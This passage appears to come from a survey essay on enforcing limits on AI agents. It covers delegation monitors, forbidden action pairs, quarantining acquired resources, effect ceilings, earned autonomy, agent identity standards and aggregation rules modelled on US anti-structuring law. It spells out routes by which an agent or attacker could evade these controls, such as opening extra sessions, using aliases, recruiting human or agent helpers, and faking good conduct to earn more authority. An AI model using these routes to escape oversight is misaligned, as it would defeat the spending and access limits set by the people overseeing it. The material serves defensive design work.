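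They also point out that performing an action and recording its result are separate operations. If a crash occurs between them, the call's outcome may be available only from the outside service. Zhu and Wang's quarantine is meant for this situation.

Giving a subagent far fewer permissions than its parent can be useful in itself. Eisenach and colleagues describe a pattern in which a small program gives an untrusted page to a new subagent with no file or network access, asks it one question, and accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", so the parent agent never reads the page. The purchasing agent could use this to check whether a supplier's e-mail confirms an order. An instruction hidden in the e-mail could hijack the subagent, but its answer could carry at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. The answer may still be wrong, and a false "yes" could lead the purchasing agent to pay for something that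 never arrives.

The L3M experiments measured how much work agents can do with restricted tools. They did not test the delegation rules, which the proofs cover. On 37 programming and system-administration tasks, with three attempts at each, agents without a shell had a success rate of 27.0 per cent. All their tools were either reversible or limited in advance. With a shell and no review of its use, the rate was 41.7 per cent. Claude Code, using the same model with its permission checks switched off, reached 59.5 per cent. The difference between the two L3M rates is a fair estimate of how much the restriction reduces success. The comparison with Claude Code is less informative because nobody had yet tuned L3M's instructions and tool descriptions.

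### Depth, irreversible actions and forbidden combinations

Agents can follow both rules and still cause harm together. The purchasing agent is allowed to read confidential prices and write to suppliers. If it gives these permissions to two different subagents, each has fewer permissions than the parent, but one can read the prices and the other can send them to suppliers.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a monitor that sits outside the model and keeps one history for the whole session, the period in which the agents work on one delegated task. The monitor has a list of forbidden pairs of actions, such as reading confidential data and sending an external message, and blocks any action that would complete a pair. Subagents inherit the list and can add to it but can't remove anything. Longer forbidden sequences catch indirect routes, such as reading a document, copying it into another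 file, and sending that file to a colleague.

The monitor also sets six limits when a session starts, and these can only decrease as agents delegate. They cap delegation depth, total "blast radius", the number of irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost.

A ceiling on depth doesn't by itself limit how many agents there are. If each agent may start b others and delegation may go d levels deep, the tree can contain

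1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ

agents. With three subagents each and two levels, this is 13. With ten each it is 111, so the company would also have to limit b or rely on a budget for the whole tree.

The ceiling on irreversible effects limits the number of actions. In one test with a ceiling of two, the monitor blocked a third money transfer. Such a limit is easy to enforce and understand, but it ignores the amount transferred, so it allows two transfers of $5,000 just as it allows two of $5.

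For the blast radius, the company gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1. An agent can use a resource only if the resource's score is no higher than what remains of the agent's allowance. A child starts with what remains of its parent's allowance, so the set of resources within reach never grows from one level to the next. Muruaga proves this for a chain of agents, each delegating to the next, but the proof doesn't cover the combined use of siblings. If a parent has used 0.2 of an allowance of 1, two children could each start with 0.8 and together use 1.6, unless the monitor counts both children's use against a single total. To limit spending across a whole tree, the company needs the rule on loans or a shared total.

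The guarantee against forbidden combinations also has conditions. For every outcome the company wants to prevent, someone must have listed at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The monitor must decide on one action at a time, as with the spending total. Otherwise, one subagent could read while another sends. If the task declared at the start explicitly allows both actions in a pair, the monitor lifts the ban on that pair, but not on longer sequences.

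Muruaga tested the monitor on the InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks. The tests supplied the attacker's tool call directly so that the results would not depend on how well the model resists manipulation.

| Attacks | Succeeded without the monitor | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with one forbidden pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
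| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the test | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The row with the missing pair is the most useful for a company that has to write such a list, because one omission let through two-fifths of the thefts that the full list had stopped. Many of the direct-harm attacks succeeded because they needed only one permitted action. The monitor checks the kind of action and the resources it affects, so it doesn't detect an unsuitable amount or payee in an otherwise permitted call.

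In 99 further scenarios with two to eight levels of delegation, the monitor allowed all 23 permissible sequences and refused the other 76. These scenarios test whether the code follows its own model, which is easier than stopping a determined attacker. With injected instructions present, the monitor lowered agents' completion rate on ordinary AgentDojo tasks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions, and by 13.9 points when the monitor refused everything that needed approval.

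### When an agent opens another session

Muruaga also tried 24 attack variants designed with full knowledge of the system. The monitor blocked all but one, which read data in one session and sent it out in another. Each session has its own history, so the monitor never had both actions in the same record. Muruaga lists this as a known limitation and excludes attackers who work across sessions from the formal claims.

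A spending cap for each session has the same weakness. If a payment service checks each payment against a 500-dollar session budget, an agent that opens m sessions can spend m times that amount, just as it could with m separately capped bank accounts. Sessions are usually easier to open than bank accounts.

The proofs about trees don't help, because each new session starts a new tree. Zhu and Wang's bound, for example, applies separately to each sum issued at a root, so it guarantees that agents can't turn 500 dollars into 700 but doesn't limit how often someone issues another 500. In L3M, a person makes the root grant, and an agent can pass authority to its children but can't grant any to itself. A payment service needs an equivalent rule that lets an agent divide its existing money among new sessions but not open a session with new money.

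The company can get this by treating itself as the root of the tree and every session as a child. Its payment program holds the day's 500 dollars and opens a session with budget b only if at least b dollars are neither spent nor lent. When the session closes, the program takes back what remains, minus the amount of any unresolved payments. The agent may then open any number of sessions, because they all draw on the same 500 dollars.

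To enforce a spending limit across subagents, the program must recognise whose money each session uses, whatever name the agent gives when opening it. If an outside payment service lets the agent open sessions directly and choose their budgets, the agent sets its own limit. The company must then enforce its cap when money leaves its accounts to fund those sessions.

Extending the history of actions across sessions is harder. A spending total can reset every midnight, but an agent that saved a confidential price list in March can still send it to a supplier in June. A monitor that cleared its history every night would allow this, while one that kept the whole history would permanently block any agent that had read the list from writing to suppliers. A workable rule has to track the saved copies of the list, as Tether does with its labels on files, and apply to any session that can open a copy.

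## When may an agent use a resource it has just acquired?

A daily total shared by all sessions limits how much the company's agents spend, but not what they buy. When the purchasing agent rents a server for 20 dollars, the payment program subtracts 20 dollars from the total, regardless of what the server can do.

An agent can have permission to buy or create a resource, and the provider can deliver it correctly, before anyone has decided whether the agent may use it. Zhu and Wang call this the "post-fulfillment activation gap" in their paper on resources that agents acquire.

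In one example, a task allows 20 dollars for one isolated computer that can only read data. The order, price, payment and receipt are all valid, but the machine arrives with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. In a second example, the rules allow one active worker, but an agent uses four aliases to enroll four. The workers are free, so a spending cap never applies. In a third, the agent buys a credential and gets a refund, but the credential keeps working. The agent can then spend the refund on another credential and hold two where the rules allow one.

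Even a careful check of the transaction may not reveal whether an acquired machine is within the limits. The price, the declared item, the receipt and everything else the monitor can learn from the transaction could be the same for a machine within the limits and one outside them. A monitor that sees only this information must give the same answer in both cases, so it either admits the bad machine or rejects the good one. It therefore has to examine what arrived or have a reliable upper bound on what the provider could deliver.

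Cloud companies already handle one form of this problem. Amazon's cloud requires separate permissions to start a machine and to give it a particular role, and Google's has a similar rule. Zhu and Wang want one procedure that works across providers and covers free accounts, credentials and new agents.

### Six steps from request to use

Their procedure separates an acquisition into six steps. For the rented server, it would work like this:

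1. **Propose.** The agent asks for one read-only server costing at most 20 dollars. A broker outside the agent checks the request against the task's grant, the signed authorisation for that task, and records what the agent should receive.
2. **Reserve.** The payment program sets aside the 20 dollars.
3. **Dispatch.** The broker saves the order and sends it to the provider with a key that identifies it, so that a retry doesn't create a second order.
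4. **Quarantine.** Whatever the provider returns goes into a store that the agent can't read.
5. **Resolve.** The system reads the provider's own records to find out what the server can do, including its role, its network access and whether anyone can copy its credentials. For any property it can't determine, it assumes a safe upper bound. If it has no such bound, the server stays in quarantine.
6. **Activate.** The monitor checks the limits against everything already active plus the new server. If the server passes, the agent gets a handle to it, and the real credential stays with the broker.

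Someone could change the server's role between inspection and activation, so the monitor repeats its checks as it records the activation. It also checks every later use. Each effect needs its own permit, which works once and only if nothing relevant has changed by the time the effect occurs.

The system tracks payment, delivery and authority separately. A company can pay 20 dollars for a server and receive it, and the system may still refuse to let the agent use it. In the refund example, only the payment status changes. The old credential still counts against the limit until there is reliable evidence that nobody can use it. The agent's statement that it deleted the credential is not enough.

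If the provider doesn't answer, the order stays unresolved. Anything that arrives later goes into quarantine and needs a new activation decision, because the limits or the agent's other resources may have changed since the order.

### Counting per owner

To stop the four free workers, the monitor must track which agent each worker belongs to. If each grant has its own limit of one, an agent with two grants can have two workers, just as it could spend 1,000 dollars from two separately capped accounts.

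Zhu and Wang count grants together if they share an issuer, a controlling owner and a policy version. The controlling owner is whoever controls the accounts, so four aliases of one agent have the same owner. Before a new policy version takes effect, the system must disable everything active under the old one, because otherwise each new version would restart the count.

Let H be the collection of active resources under one owner, including their relations to each other, and let e be a new resource. Each current grant Γ has a rule Φ_Γ, which is true for collections it considers safe. The monitor activates e only if

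Φ_Γ(H with e added) is true for every current grant Γ in the group.

If H already contains a worker and any of these grants allows only one, the monitor refuses a second worker, no matter which grant the agent used to request it.

Because the rules apply to the whole collection, they can also forbid combinations. For example, the agent may hold a credential for reading secrets or one for publishing, but not both. A list of allowed credentials can't express this, since a list that includes both also allows the pair. Muruaga's monitor applied similar bans to sequences of actions. This ban applies earlier, when an agent with one of the credentials tries to activate the other, so it also blocks an agent that would have used the two for unrelated jobs.

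The rules must be downward closed, meaning that a safe collection of resources stays safe when someone removes or weakens a resource. "At most one worker" meets this condition but "at least one backup server" doesn't, so Zhu and Wang treat requirements like the second as task goals rather than safety rules. Without this condition, an agent could violate a rule simply because a credential expired on schedule.

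Splitting an order into smaller ones doesn't help the agent either. The monitor compares each part with everything already active. It admits the parts that fit, and the first one that doesn't fit stays in quarantine. The sequence of requests therefore matters, because an agent that activates a publishing credential early may be unable to get the reading credential its task needs.

### Eight guarantees and their assumptions

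Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties of their model:

- Paying for, receiving or inspecting a resource never makes it usable.
- Every usable resource traces back to exactly one current grant.
- The resources active under one owner always satisfy all that owner's current limits together.
- Splitting an acquisition or spreading it over aliases and grants doesn't get around the limits.
- A crash or retry can't turn one delivered resource into two active ones.
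- A refund doesn't make room for another resource.
- After a relevant change of policy, identity or resource, old permits and handles can't authorise new effects.
- Every effect the system accepts lies within what the resource's activation allowed, and the resource is still current at that moment.

The proofs use eleven assumptions, of which three matter most. The first is complete mediation, meaning that every action and every delivery of a new resource goes through the broker. If a provider sends a working key straight to the agent, the quarantine has already failed. The versions for two programming agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, cover only calls to registered tool servers, not the shell commands and direct network connections that programming agents use constantly.

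The system also needs accurate and complete records from providers, because it uses them to determine what a server can do. If the records omit a role, the monitor will approve a server that is more powerful than it appears. An upper bound doesn't prevent this, because it helps only when a property is known to be uncertain.

The third assumption is that the system can determine who controls each account. If the evidence about an alias is ambiguous, the system refuses the request. But if a provider's identity check wrongly classifies the alias as an independent customer, the monitor counts two owners where there is one.

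As with the spending total, the system must also leave no gap between the check and the effect. Either the system must use up the permit and accept the effect in one indivisible step, or the receiving service must redeem the permit itself.

Zhu and Wang also examined how much of this information existing sources supply. They checked 32 published items, drawn from four protocols for payments, commerce, agents and tools and from AISI's RepliBench, for each of 39 facts that activation requires. In 1,230 of the 1,248 comparisons (98.6 per cent), the item didn't supply the fact. No single item was sufficient, and neither was any combination of items for the same kind of resource. This is partly because the items serve other purposes; a payment record, for example, isn't meant to describe a server's network access. A company using the procedure would still have to get most of the facts directly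 from its providers.

### What the authors' own test cases can show

The main test used 60 scripted sequences of events, 12 for each of five kinds of resource: paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and child agents. The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It stopped 25 of the unsafe sequences at activation, 5 at delivery and 10 at the moment of effect. A separately written checker gave the same result in every case and detected all 89 deliberate changes to the records.

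For comparison, Zhu and Wang built six simplified monitors that each checked only part of the transaction, such as the amount. All six accepted all 60 sequences, including the unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang had designed the sequences to pass these monitors, so the result illustrates the argument about z but, as they acknowledge, doesn't measure the failure rate of any real payment or access system.

A further test connected real software components in stages. Components of Codex and Gemini CLI each made tool calls for nine cases, 18 in total, which then went through the broker to Docker, a program that runs containers. The two harmless cases finished. The other 16 included missing permits, altered requests and containers whose settings changed after inspection. In 6 of these, the system refused before creating a container. In the other 10, it created a container but made no unauthorised request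 to start it. Two of those 10 began with a permitted start and then tried to reuse its certificate, which the system refused.

The tests involved no language model or outside provider. The people who wrote the rules also chose the faults, and they had probably written a rule for any fault they thought of. The results are therefore good evidence that the program follows its design in these cases, but a company can't use them to estimate how often it would stop an attacker.

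### The ceiling theorem

The activation procedure judges each new resource separately. Zhang and Zhang instead start from the effect ceiling, which bounds what the agent can do with all its resources. The user fixes a ceiling B, a set of permitted effects such as reading the order folder and paying listed suppliers. At time t, only part of B may be in force. This part is the agent's active authority Pₜ. If the software around the agent proposes a different authority Qₜ, the monitor keeps only the part below the ceiling:

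Pₜ = Qₜ ∩ B.

For an action a, let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor checks when the agent requests the action, and let Eff(S, a) be the effects that actually occur when it runs in state S. The theorem is that, for every action the monitor admits,

Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B.

The first of the proof's three inclusions is an assumption that no action does more than the request the monitor checked. The second is the monitor's rule for admitting actions, and the third follows from the intersection. Under complete mediation, every protected effect comes from an admitted action, so the result covers them all. A subagent's authority lies within its parent's, so tracing its parents back leads to a ceiling that a user issued. The monitor, its rules and its records must also be outside the agent's control.

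The proof is short because the first inclusion assumes the hardest part. That inclusion fails, for example, when a harness loads a network tool without notifying the monitor. A system-call monitor could supply the missing information on the agent's own machine, but not for a server rented elsewhere. The company would need something like the resolve step to find out what that server can do.

Each action must fit within one grant, but an agent with several grants can use them one after another, so the theorem doesn't rule out leaks. Zhang and Zhang's ceiling is a set of effects, so it doesn't limit totals either; they handle budgets separately. The company would still need its shared spending total. If it wanted to ban combinations, it would also need rules that apply to everything an owner holds.

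### When a grant lapses

An agent can change in a way the user did not approve while staying below its ceiling. Suppose the company authorises the purchasing agent while it uses one provider's model, and the harness later switches to another provider's. The cap and supplier list still apply, but nobody at the company has evaluated the new model for this work.

Zhang and Zhang therefore have each grant list the kinds of change it can remain valid after, which they call its transition envelope. The grant remains valid only if every change observed since the user issued it is of a listed kind. After any other change, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well below the ceiling.

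They describe six overlapping kinds of change that a monitor should watch for:

- changes to the model, instructions, memory or other software that controls the agent
- new tools, credentials or network access
- new or altered subagents
- a new phase of the task
- outside text that becomes part of the agent's lasting memory or instructions
- changes to the monitor, sandbox or approval rules

A new phase of work can matter even when the agent's software stays the same. When the purchasing agent moves from comparing offers to placing orders, its mistakes start to cost money. A check that only compares lists of tools would miss this change. Tying the grant to an exact copy of the agent's state would be too strict, because the grant would be suspended whenever the agent saved a note.

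Zhang and Zhang present no measurements, but they propose recording how often grants persist after a change, actions then exceed their original limits, harmless changes cause a suspension, and users must authorise the agent again. Without such data, nobody knows how often a transition envelope would interrupt an agent. A provider may also change its model without telling customers, and the monitor can't respond if it doesn't detect the change.

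Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, recalculates an agent's authority when its circumstances change. The calculation uses evidence such as test reports, and each piece must pass two checks. It must be valid, and the conditions under which it supports a claim about the agent must still hold. If Xₜ describes the agent and its surroundings at time t, the usable evidence is

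E*ₜ = {e : Valid(e, t) and Applicable(e, Xₜ)}.

A policy then determines how much authority the resulting claims justify, always within a ceiling that the user or company has declared.

If a trading agent passed its tests in calm markets, the test report is still genuine during a severe disruption, but it no longer applies. The policy might then lower the agent's trading limits or restrict it to recommending trades. The agent itself has not changed, and market conditions are not among Zhang and Zhang's six kinds of change.

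Shajari also deals with actions approved before the recalculation. Each version of the agent's authority has a number. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 and queues it, and a lower trading limit then produces version 42. The final checkpoint rejects the order, which needs a new approval under version 42. Otherwise, the agent could keep trading under the old limit until the queue was empty.

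Shajari credits Zhang and Zhang with the closest earlier structure, in which authority has a fixed ceiling and evidence controls it below that ceiling. Shajari's main addition is an explicit route from evidence, through claims about the agent, to authority. The tests used scripted scenarios in one trading application with a simulated broker. A local gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached the broker. The tests didn't cover the harder case, in which authority changes after the gateway's last check but before the broker accepts the order.

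The two approaches differ in what happens when the people who set them up overlook something. A transition envelope lists permitted changes, so an unlisted change suspends the grant if the monitor detects it. Under Shajari's definition, a report stops applying only when one of its recorded conditions fails. If the testers forgot to record that they had assumed calm markets, the report would still support full authority during a crash. The envelope is therefore the safer default for changes to the agent itself. Recalculation is more useful for changes in the agent's surroundings, which may be too frequent for a person to review individually.

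### Earned autonomy

Employers often give new staff a small budget and raise it as they prove reliable. A company could likewise start its purchasing agent at 100 dollars a day, raise the limit to 300 after twenty correct orders, and later raise it to 500. Zhang and Zhang call this earned autonomy and accept it below a ceiling that good conduct must never raise. The agent's active authority may shrink at any time and may grow when the evidence named in the grant is available.

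The reason is that the agent can produce this evidence by behaving well for as long as necessary. An attacker who controls the agent can have it place twenty correct orders and misuse the larger budget afterwards. Suppose a company has a series of limits

B₁ ⊆ B₂ ⊆ … ⊆ Bₖ,

and the agent can earn every increase through its own conduct. Zhang and Zhang prove that the company can then guarantee only Bₖ, even while the agent is still at B₁. If the last stage removes all limits, the company has no guarantee at all.

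The guarantee is stronger if raising the agent's limit requires something the agent can't produce, such as a finance director's signature or an independent evaluation. This works only if every route to the higher limit has the same requirement. A signature also adds little protection if the director has read only the agent's own account of its work.

Giving an agent authority in stages still limits the damage from honest mistakes. An agent that misreads quantities in its first week can waste only 100 dollars a day instead of 500. Its record is weaker evidence of how it will handle attacks, because an agent that has filled hundreds of orders correctly may still obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice.

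Zhang and Zhang warn that active authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there, because evidence accumulates and never expires. They suggest withdrawing any permission the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces the damage from ordinary errors but doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee, since the agent can earn the permission again the same way.

### The cost of a low ceiling

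A low ceiling interrupts useful work, but the theorem is nearly worthless if the ceiling is high. Zhang and Zhang offer no general method for choosing the ceiling.

For a daily spending limit, a company can at least roughly compare the savings from a higher limit with the added loss if an attacker takes over the agent. Suppose a 500-dollar limit would stop legitimate purchases 12 times a year, a 2,000-dollar limit would do so once, and each interruption costs 40 dollars of staff time. The higher limit then saves 440 dollars a year. If an attacker spends up to the limit every day for five days before anyone notices, the higher limit adds 7,500 dollars to the loss. Assuming at most one such attack a year, the savings exceed the expected added loss only if the chance of an attack is below 440/7,500, or about 6 per cent a year. If the company would notice on the first day, the added loss is 1,500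 dollars and the threshold rises to about 29 per cent.

These figures are invented, and the calculation leaves out some drawbacks of a low ceiling. A task may stop halfway, after the company has paid for part of it. Frequent requests for more authority also cause approval fatigue. Agents sometimes look for ways around an obstacle, so a ceiling that blocks ordinary work gives them more occasions to look for another account or credential.

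The company could keep a low ceiling for routine purchases and issue a separate grant, limited to one supplier and one day, when somebody needs a printer. Under Zhang and Zhang's theorem, the new grant adds its permitted effects to those of the old one. In Zhu and Wang's system, the collection of resources must satisfy every current grant of the same owner, so a more generous grant doesn't relax an older limit. That protects the company if someone issues a grant carelessly, but an administrator who wants to allow a second worker must first replace the grant that allows only one.

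## Which limits depend on people and companies outside the system?

The company can refuse to let its agent have a second worker, but it can't stop a stranger from hiring one at the agent's request. Zhu and Wang's model excludes such cases, along with covert offline resources and real-world consequences that nobody can observe. Only the person or firm through which the agent acts might be able to limit what it does by these routes.

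### Accounts, helpers and money elsewhere

Suppose the purchasing agent tries to open an account with a cloud provider that has no connection to the company. A monitor at the boundary may block the request if the agent signs up from its own machine. But if the agent persuades a freelancer to sign up on her own computer, only an ordinary e-mail goes through the monitor. Only the provider can then limit what the account does, and it has no reason to link the account to the company.

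The helper could also be another firm's agent, whose monitor enforces that firm's cap. Let C₀ be the purchasing company's daily cap and C₁, …, Cₙ the caps of n other firms whose agents will buy things on request. Even if every monitor works perfectly, the purchasing agent can cause spending of up to

C₀ + C₁ + … + Cₙ

in a day. With four other firms and caps of 500 dollars each, that is 2,500 dollars. Each firm has limited its own loss, but nobody has limited the total.

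An agent might also borrow money, or earn it by translating documents online. The company's cap doesn't cover earnings, and it covers loans only if the agent borrows in the company's name. The company can warn its bank and regular suppliers that only the finance director may take on debt, but it can't warn every lender.

Existing law offers some protection against unwanted purchases, though it wasn't written for AI agents. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, a report on a 2026 conference, cites the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson as saying that credit card regulations currently provide the protection against fraudulent online purchases by agents. There is also a body of law on delegation, written for human representatives such as real estate agents.

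| What happens | Who could enforce a limit | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| A freelancer opens an account for the agent | The account's provider | Whom the account is for |
| Someone buys goods at the agent's request | Her bank or employer | Who asked her to |
| Another firm's agent places an order | That firm's monitor | What other firms have bought for the same agent |
| The agent earns money online | The service that holds the money | Which other accounts the agent has |
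| The agent takes out a loan | The lender | Whom the borrower acts for, and its other debts |

### What an identity check establishes

Providers can learn some of this by checking customers' identities. When someone buys a cashier's cheque, money order or similar instrument with 3,000 dollars or more in cash, a US bank must either verify that the buyer has an account there or check and record the buyer's identification (the section after § 5324 in govinfo's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). For reports on large cash transactions, the federal regulations in GPO (2013) don't let a bank write only "known customer" in place of the identification details.

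A check like this identifies, at best, the person at the counter. If the freelancer shows her own passport, the bank learns her real name but not that she is acting for an agent. Online, even her name may be uncertain. Frances Zelazny of Prove, which sells identity checks, said at the same conference that credit cards aren't strongly bound to an identity. She recommends tying a biometric, such as a face or fingerprint, to the account. That would make it harder to sign up under a false name, but the account holder could still let an agent use the account afterwards.

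*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes people giving their own credentials to an agent as a common pattern. A business that deals with such an agent may struggle to tell it from the human customer. Access keys don't help, because anyone with a copy can use them. A service can require proof that whoever presents a token also holds a matching secret key. This makes stolen tokens less useful, but it doesn't stop a helper who uses her own key for the agent.

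Some services, such as those that offer WorkOS's anonymous sign-up, don't ask for an identity. On a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain, there may be no provider that could ask for one. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single private key controls the basic type of account on Ethereum, a large blockchain. Software can generate any number of these keys without anyone's permission.

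Newer Ethereum accounts can be programs with their own rules, such as a spending limit or an expiry date. These rules apply even if the agent has escaped its sandbox, as long as it can't change the program. However, the agent can also create a basic account without such rules and receive money there. An exchange that converts the account's coins into ordinary money could check who owns them, but the agent can avoid this check by spending the coins directly.

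### How US banks add up one person's cash

US banks must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars, and the law partly addresses customers who try to avoid a report by making several smaller ones. Under the federal regulation *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* (eCFR), several cash transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than 10,000 dollars in one business day. The bank adds up cash paid in and cash paid out separately, across all its domestic branches. Weekend deposits count towards the next business day.

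FinCEN, the Treasury bureau responsible for these reports, applied the rule to a money-transfer company in a 2003 ruling, *Currency Transaction Reporting*. A customer gave 7,000 dollars in cash to each of two outlets on the same day, to be wired to the same person. Neither outlet knew about the other transaction, but the company behind them knew about both, so it had to report the 14,000 dollars. The company would have had to report the cash even if the money had gone to two different people, because it all came from one customer.

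If the outlets had belonged to two unconnected companies, each would have counted only 7,000 dollars and neither would have had to report. An institution must report if the cash it knows it received from or on behalf of one person that day exceeds 10,000 dollars. No institution has to calculate the person's total across institutions, because none has the others' records.

The law deals with this gap by making structuring a crime. Section 5324 forbids anyone to arrange transactions at one or more institutions to evade a report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The regulatory definition, which the website QuickCen reproduces, covers cash transactions of any amount, on one or more days, by a person acting alone or with others.

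### What carries over to agents

Providers of accounts and computing power could also add up what is obtained from them "by or on behalf of" one person. A cloud company that offers one free server per customer would then apply that limit across all accounts that serve the same customer, much as Zhu and Wang count resources per controlling owner. The ruling also suggests keeping the count at a company that has records of more of an agent's activity. For example, a payment company that serves thousands of shops has many more records of an agent's purchases than a single online shop does.

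Ordinary business records can be enough to connect accounts. Under the casino version of the rule, FindLaw's *§ 31.1021.313 Aggregation*, a casino's knowledge includes what it learns from examining its books, logs and computer files. A cloud company could similarly compare payment details and log-in records. But shared details don't prove that accounts have a common owner, because unrelated customers may use the same office network.

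The cash rule requires a report, so a bank can add up the day's transactions after closing time. A spending cap has to stop the payment, so a provider that enforces one needs the current total before each payment and has to refuse the payment when that total is unavailable. These requirements would make a count shared across many providers slow or unreliable.

The offence of structuring, which means splitting deposits to avoid a report, applies less well to agents because it requires that purpose and relies on fear of prison. A person who tells her agent to split deposits for this reason has the purpose herself. But an agent may open a second account as a routine step that nobody requested, and a prison sentence can't deter software. Splitting cash also takes a person time because she has to visit each counter, while an agent can fill in forty sign-up forms in an afternoon.

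Limits are also harder to enforce when one person owns several companies. BankersOnline (2006), a site for bank staff, advised that banks don't add up the cash of separate companies merely because they have the same owner. FinCEN issued guidance on businesses with a common owner in 2012. For agents, a limit counted per company would be easy to avoid wherever registering a company is cheap. Counting per controlling owner would prevent this, but it requires providers to find out who controls each company.

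### Standards for agent identity

To add up accounts across providers, somebody has to recognise which ones belong to the same agent or owner, and there is no generally accepted way to do this yet. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced on 17 February, supports industry-led standards and open protocols and includes research on how agents can prove their identity. Its guidelines will be voluntary, so providers can keep anonymous sign-up.

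The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, is doing the more specific work. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. These include OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with a limited token instead of the user's password, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that other programs can verify. The paper's open questions include how to bind an agent's identity to a human's and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

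The paper limited the first phase to companies' own agents and excluded outside agents from untrusted sources, but a cloud provider has to deal with those outside agents on its sign-up page. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST later said at the 2026 conference that the centre had received around 650 responses and would widen the scope to include consumer uses.

NIST's August post recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates it. This is harder for consumers' agents, because a shop has little or no control over how a customer's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for log-in standards, is working on ways to bind an agent's credentials to a user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage. In September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

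*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out NIST's principles for these systems. Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it shouldn't be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles.

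NIST plans demonstrations and eventually a practice guide. In mid-November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI under a September executive order.) Companies have principles to follow, but NIST has not yet given them a tested design.

Blockchain developers are writing standards too. One proposed Ethereum standard sets up registries of agents' identities and reputations. Xia and colleagues counted 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents, of which only 2 were final, although they note that developers often deploy drafts.

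Partial adoption would help the providers that check identities more than it would help the purchasing company. If 95 out of 100 cloud providers required a traceable identity, those 95 could enforce their own limits per customer, but the agent could still get an account from one of the other five.

### The privacy objection

If every agent must be linked to a person, records of agents' actions also reveal what people do. An agent may look up a disease, book a clinic and buy the medicine, and anyone who can combine those records learns about its user's illness. Some people have good reasons to hide their names, such as an employee reporting a crime at work or someone escaping a violent partner. Others have no identity documents and would lose access altogether. A central register would also attract attackers, and Biometric Update notes that national identity databases are occasionally breached.

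One way to protect a person's privacy is to give services a pseudonym instead of the person's name. An issuer checks the person's identity, records which pseudonym is theirs, and reveals this only under a court order. If the person has the same pseudonym everywhere, services can still combine their records about that person. A different pseudonym for each service prevents this, but then only the issuer can add up what the person's agents do across services.

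Cryptography can reduce how much the issuer learns. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so an agent could prove that a verified person is responsible for it without identifying that person. Xia and colleagues describe a proposed Ethereum standard that uses such proofs when agents register. But a proof that somebody is responsible doesn't limit how many agents or accounts that person has.

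A limit without names is possible in principle. Suppose an issuer gives each verified person five tokens a day, each good for up to 100 dollars of spending. It uses a blind signature, a method of signing a token without seeing its serial number, so it can't later tell who spent which token. Payment services accept a payment only with enough unused tokens and check the serial numbers against a shared list. One person's tokens then allow at most

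5 × 100 = 500 dollars

a day, however many accounts or agents use them. This works only if every payment service requires tokens and nobody can collect two sets. People could also sell their tokens, and an agent that bought them from strangers would exceed the limit with the strangers' help.

Services could also require identification only when the stakes are high, as US banks do for cheques bought with 3,000 dollars or more in cash. NIST's principles likewise let organisations consider the risk of an agent's transactions. Such thresholds would leave most everyday errands anonymous, but customers could avoid identification by splitting a large transaction into smaller ones, which a service can't add up if it doesn't recognise returning customers.

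The case for binding agents to people is therefore strongest for services that provide money, computing power or credentials, because an agent that isn't tied to a person can multiply its limits there. The case is weak for reading public web pages, and a rule that covered every agent everywhere would sacrifice a lot of privacy for little additional control.

### Harm from permitted actions

An agent can also cause harm when everyone knows who it is and each of its actions is allowed. Suppose the purchasing company is secretly planning to open an office in another city. To furnish it, the agent asks one supplier for the price of 40 desks, another for the cost of a delivery to the new address, and an electrician for a visit on 3 March. All three are on the approved list, and each needs the information it receives. But they use the same online sales platform, which sells data to a competitor.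 From the three requests, the competitor can work out the new office's size, location and opening date.

Booth and colleagues ask how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. Here the combination happens outside the company, where the company's monitor has no records.

A limit on combinations, like Zhu and Wang's ban on combining reading secrets with publishing, could prevent the leak. But it would also stop an agent that had read the office plan from writing to suppliers, so the agent couldn't furnish the office. A narrower rule could forbid telling any one supplier more than one of the three facts, but the competitor would still learn all three even if the agent followed it.

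The company could instead forbid the agent from sending out all three facts, even to different suppliers. That rule would work if the monitor recognised the facts in the messages, but someone would have to realise in advance that the combination was sensitive. An agent with 40 kinds of permitted action has 780 possible pairs of them and 9,880 possible groups of three, too many to review individually.

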